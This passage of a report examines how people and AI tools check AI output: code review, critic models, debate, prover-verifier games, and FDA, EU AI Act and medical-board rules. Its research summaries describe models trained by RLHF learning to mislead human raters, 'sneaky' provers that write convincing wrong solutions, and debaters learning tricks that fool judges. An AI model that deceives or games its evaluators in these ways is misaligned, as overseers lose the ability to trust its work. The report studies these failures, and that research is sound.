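| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

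These shares understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that got no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Meanwhile, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number she approved without comment.

Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers only undo a change after somebody notices a problem, so this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

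### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists its possible errors, so that the reviewer can go straight to them. OpenAI trained one for code, called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in review.
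2. Models wrote several critiques of each program. Contractors rated them, partly on whether they caught the inserted bug and whether they complained about bugs that didn't exist.
3. Another model learned to predict these ratings.
4. Further training adjusted the critic towards critiques with high predicted ratings.
5. For each new program, software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticized.

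A larger bonus in the last step produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also report more imaginary ones.

The human reviewers in the test had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On errors ChatGPT made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT, but more than unaided reviewers.

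McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Some of the difference could come from critiques persuading reviewers of faults that weren't real. About three quarters of the critic's reports also led to no substantial change, so much of the reading was wasted.

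### Code review at work

Developers are more likely to use a critic if it rarely wastes their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole code base and run programs. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Their estimate of what a comment is worth is

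P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the harm a false alarm does. Suppose checking a comment takes £10 of a developer's time and a false alarm does another £5 of harm. A comment about a bug that would cost £200 is worth making if the chance that it is correct is above 15/205, or about 7%. A comment that could save only £12 is worth making only if that chance is above 15/17, or about 88%.

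At OpenAI, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's coding agent. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures suggest that developers found many of the comments useful, but they don't measure accuracy exactly, because a developer can change code to satisfy a mistaken comment.

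Trębacz and colleagues can't show how many bugs the developers would have missed without the AI reviewer. They report that fewer merged changes now need later fixes, but they give no figure and had no comparison group. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

In the traffic-light trial, which had a comparison group, physicians who saw other models' ratings scored higher, but the overall score doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

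### Debate

A critic may be wrong, so the reviewer also needs someone to challenge its criticism. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can still recognize it once the opponent points it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two models that could read the story debated each question for three rounds, one assigned the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each model wrote its argument without seeing the other's for that round. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched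 the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only the marked quotations.

Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate. They scored 78% when a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong with equal probability, and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. An expert who reads one model's case for its own answer is in the single-adviser arrangement, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. (A real adviser is usually right more than half the time, so she will be misled less often than these judges were.)

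The judges could not read the source document, as an expert normally can. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive results for debate come from experiments with this restriction. It also warns that a debate may become too long or too sophisticated for a person to follow.

In experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, rather than about a text hidden from them. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

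| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two models debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. But people started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with roughly 90 people in the debate group, their final score isn't clearly above 50%. The difference between the final scores for debate and for a single adviser could also be due to chance. Voting gave a more convincing result. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't help (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after).

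These participants were laypeople, and experts may gain less. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and colleagues (2026) in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. A cardiologist who knows more about a case than either model could lose time or be talked out of a correct view. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a comparison of oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

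### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also train the model to write work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate but solved each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

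The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it tries to be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it tries to be wrong and convincing.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

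If v is how far a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem and role, the prover's reward is

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | +v | −v |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −v | +v |
| Average score or below | −1 | −1 |

Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at checking the helpful solutions, although only the small model, and no people, had checked solutions during training. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions.

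The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid this loss by solving the problem in its own way and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

The method needs training problems with known answers, which is a serious limit for law or medicine. The game raises what Zhu and colleagues call error verifiability only if the helpful prover's mistakes also become easier to spot. Better checking of its solutions overall doesn't show that this happens.

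### Models that learn to win approval

A person who rates answers for preference training can only reward what looks right to her, so a model may learn to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reading questions and programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training in which a second model imitates human ratings and scores the answers. (For the programs, the researchers used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval.)

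People then judged the answers, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. After the model was trained, they approved more of its answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong reading answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model had learned to invent supporting evidence for reading answers, and to write faulty programs that were hard to read and passed the checkers' own tests.

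Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The model that gave the scores was never given the story, so it could reward only plausibility. The model being trained was given an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When they fixed these problems for one version of the training, and also switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment.

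Given the reply, the original percentages are a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, though, and the flawed experiment is still informative about cases where neither the model nor its grader can tell what is true. In those cases, training for approval rewards persuasion. Experts who rate work beyond their skill are in a similar position to that grader. Critics and debates could help them give better ratings, but a model can learn to exploit an AI judge too. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned tricks that fooled the judge.

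### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer is often made by the same company as the AI author, or is the same model with different instructions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that when AI evaluates AI, there is no external ground truth, so a model that has consistently learned an error in training will repeat it in every attempt.

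Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a batch of contracts, and 15 of them come from a misreading of the law that the reviewing model shares. If the reviewing model catches 80% of the other 85, it misses 17 of those and all 15 of the shared ones. A second copy of the reviewing model might catch most of the 17, but no number of copies will catch the 15, and the lawyer will see that every copy marked those clauses as fine.

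Some evidence supports the worry. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the prover, being a similar model, could predict the verifier's mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

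Using a reviewer from another model family should help avoid shared mistakes, but different models learn from much of the same text and may still make the same ones. Trębacz and colleagues used the same underlying model as author and reviewer, and they report that the reviewer was about as useful on AI-written code as on human-written code. However, when they gave the reviewer less computation, the share of known bugs it caught fell faster on AI-written code. The test also included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't reveal kinds of bugs that both the model and people miss.

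### False assurances and false alarms

An AI reviewer can show something like automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing. The experiment covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

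True notes barely helped, while false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because they led the model to look for the check and find it.

Telling the models to treat assurances with suspicion didn't reliably work. The best such instruction improved accuracy at first but failed on new code. When each note was first checked against the code in a separate request, and the auditor then saw which notes were false, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

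A human reviewer at the end of such a chain may see only "no problems found" and cannot tell whether the auditor examined the code or accepted the tool's result. This gives a company with limited time a reason to verify the assurances first, although most people would start with the warnings.

### Who answers for an automated check?

Reviewers are also there to take responsibility. If one AI writes a change, another approves it and the change exposes patients' records, neither AI can answer to the patients. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't establish whether using a second AI made such mistakes more or less likely, but someone at each company still had to deal with the result.

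A person's name on an approval isn't enough if she hasn't examined the work, and we can't tell from the software company's silent approvals whether anyone did. He and colleagues recommend that organizations decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer review. A manager who makes that decision can at least be answerable for the policy, even though nobody has checked the individual changes.

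### Easier judgments and transferred trust

Whether an AI helper makes checking easier depends on what it gives the expert.

| What the helper provides | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|
| An input that makes a program fail | Run the program and confirm that the result is wrong |
| A quotation that contradicts a draft | Read the quotation in context |
| A solution in short, explicit steps | Check that each step follows |
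| An opinion that a treatment plan is risky | Find other evidence, or trust the model |
| A report of no errors | Search for errors herself, or trust the model |

In the first three rows, the expert does a smaller check instead of a hard search, much as with the highlighted path in the mazes. An engineer can test a failing input in a minute, even if they might never have found it themselves. Such cases are common in programming, mathematics and work with a definite source document, but rarer in prognosis or strategy, where a critic's objection may be as hard to judge as the original advice.

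Even in programming, an AI critic that finds three real bugs may have missed a fourth. Unless the task allows a formal proof that a proof checker can confirm, the engineer has to rely on the critic's record or read the rest of the code. She can plant errors to estimate that the critic catches, say, 80% of bugs like those, but she still won't know whether it missed one in the code she is reviewing.

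## What do laws and professional rules require a reviewer to be able to see and do?

Companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully their staff check AI-written code or contracts. In medicine and public administration, lawmakers and licensing boards also set requirements. In the United States, developers of some medical software can avoid device regulation by letting doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations. The European Union makes human oversight a condition for selling a high-risk AI system.

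### The US exemption for software that doctors can review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Congress excluded some of this software from the device category in 2016. According to the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on January 29, 2026, a program is excluded only if it meets four criteria.

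1. It does not acquire or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations, without directing her or replacing her judgment.
4. Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

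The first criterion rules out software that reads mammograms or X-rays, however good its explanations are.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should also list the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. The software should show the relevant details for each patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer can meet the criterion in another way.

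Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on the evidence it gives the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs and another ranks treatments for depression, both by analyzing a database of clinical studies. The cancer program isn't a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient, while the depression program is a device because it does neither.

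A study report gives a doctor evidence she can check, but much of the other information the FDA asks for is about the software's general accuracy rather than the recommendation in front of her. The FDA also faults a program that suggests follow-up after mammograms, partly because it doesn't show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A developer might respond by adding a SHAP chart, which would seldom help a doctor catch mistakes. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations doctors must catch.

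A program that meets all four criteria doesn't need the FDA's clearance or approval, so the doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's.

### Decisions that cannot wait

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. In one example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program predicted events in the next 24 hours. Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

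The guidance gives examples of time-critical decisions but no general cut-off. The National Law Review notes that the term "time-critical" could cover many health care settings, which leaves developers with some risk.

The FDA is right that a doctor can't review evidence she has no time to read, but the heart-sound experiment showed that having time isn't enough.

Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but the FDA's device rules apply, and they can require the developer to submit evidence first. The FDA (2026) is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper that asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterward.

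### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, such as hospitals and employers, who use them. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to two kinds of high-risk system. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

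Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also, but only "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. A provider can therefore comply without giving a faithful explanation of every output.

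Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

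Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a system has a stop button than to confirm that a doctor remains aware of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not help much. Checking whether doctors catch planted errors would be a better test, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

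Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her if she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a system covered by Annex III, excluding systems for critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant could learn that a score put her below the cut-off for interview, but the article doesn't entitle her to know what happened inside the model.

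### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Already applies, in a softer form since July 2026 |
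| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | Already applies |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | August 2, 2026, but see below |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for the products in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

Under the revised Article 4, employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data wouldn't be enough. It doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

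A person refused a loan this winter can't count on the right to an explanation in Article 86. The right should have applied since August 2, because the new regulation doesn't mention it and, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the dates of duties the amendments don't specifically address are unchanged. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 for Annex III. The amended Article 111 also says that, apart from the Act's outright prohibitions, operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then are covered only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this excludes almost every system in use today, though a court might read it differently.

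The same article could delay the other duties well beyond the dates in the table. A provider can keep selling new copies of an older system without meeting them, as long as the system's design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they don't change.

### One hospital tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a program that reads the records of stable adults with pneumonia and ranks antibiotics for a doctor to consider. It shows the doctor the guideline it followed, the record entries it matched to the guideline, and any missing test results. Small changes to the program would alter its legal status in the United States.

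| Version of the program | Is it a device under the FDA's guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As described, with a plain account of how it works and how well | Probably not | The doctor can review the basis |
| Doesn't show which entries in the record it used | Yes | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Also analyzes the chest X-ray | Yes | Fails the first criterion |
| Also sounds an alarm for sepsis | Yes | Gives a specific, urgent directive, so it fails the third and fourth |

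In the EU, showing the doctor the evidence would not exempt the program from regulation. All four versions would probably be medical devices that need an outside assessment, because EU device law covers software that informs treatment decisions. They would then also be high-risk AI systems, subject to Articles 13 and 14 from August 2028 unless the company had put the program on the market before then and had not changed its design since. The European Commission can limit these duties where device law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify when.

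The patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III doesn't include choosing antibiotics. It does include triage of emergency patients, so a program that decided who should be seen first could be covered.

The first version of the program could reach American doctors without any regulator testing it. European rules require an outside assessment, but Article 14 doesn't specify how often doctors must catch the program's mistakes either.

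### What medical boards expect of the doctor

American doctors also answer to state medical boards, which license and discipline them. The boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, advises in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm.

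A doctor who follows the pneumonia program's first choice should be able to give her reasons. If she has none, she may have fallen below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she chooses another antibiotic, she should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

The policy treats following an AI's recommendation a little differently from disagreeing with it. It says a doctor should generally disagree because the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. But several antibiotics may be acceptable, and she may simply prefer the second on the list. A cautious doctor could conclude that following the AI is safer for her license, which would encourage the overreliance the policy warns against.

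The policy allows opaque models because they may benefit patients. A doctor who uses one doesn't have to explain each step, but she should offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output and say why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. It is fair to ask her to justify her decision, since she can do so from the patient's condition and the medical evidence. But asking her to interpret an opaque model encourages guessing, and a plausible guess in the patient's notes could mislead the next doctor who reads them.

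In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) compares the boards' 2024 policy with recent research, including a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has since announced a workgroup that will review the policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines. The workgroup will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, for which the policy offers much less guidance.

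### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a professional with the right information and authority can catch an AI's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this assumption is usually false. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require "meaningful human review".

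Green argues that these policies make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing them, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. Agencies and vendors gain a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, they can blame the caseworker or clerk who approved the decision. Green also notes that governments often promote algorithms as "evidence-based" but rarely cite evidence that human oversight works.

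He proposes letting agencies use algorithms, but not to make decisions alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a reviewer. It must also show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency then publishes the justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and it has been approved.

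The evidence supports Green's proposal better than his broader claim about what people can do. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed their tool's racial gap, though nobody knows whether their decisions became more accurate. Oversight seems to work in some jobs and fail in others, which is a good reason to test it in each. The FDA partly anticipates Green, because its guidance uses research on automation bias to exclude urgent decisions. For other decisions, the FDA still assumes that a doctor who has the information will use it well.

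Green's proposal has drawbacks too. A small agency may not have enough cases to show that its reviewers catch errors, and public approval takes time. If current decisions are bad, people will keep suffering from them in the meantime. An agency could reduce this harm by running a limited trial, as long as it decided beforehand what result would make it stop.

### Why a named reviewer may still matter

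Catching errors is only one reason to have a reviewer. A person who loses a benefit also needs someone who must give reasons and consider new evidence, and who can reverse the decision. Green himself worries that people affected by automated decisions often can't inspect or challenge them. The medical boards' policy shows how a named professional can help. A patient can ask why the doctor followed the AI, and a board can discipline a doctor who can't explain.

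Reviewing only contested decisions may also be easier than reviewing every decision. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 200 people in 10,000 decisions. A caseworker who checks everything will see one such error in every 50 cases. If 100 of the 200 appeal, along with 300 people whose refusals were correct, one appeal in four will be justified. The reviewer has good reason to look closely, and the people who appeal can tell her things that weren't in the file.

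But the other 100 people get no help, and they may be the least able to complain or may not know that an AI was involved. An appeal also comes too late for a patient whose sepsis the software missed. So if the agency wants to rely on reviewers to prevent harm, it still needs the evidence Green asks for.

If a vendor hides an AI program's inputs and a hospital gives the doctor too little time to check the program's advice, the vendor and the hospital share the blame with the doctor for what she misses. State medical boards can discipline only the doctor, so patients need another way to hold the vendor and the hospital to account.
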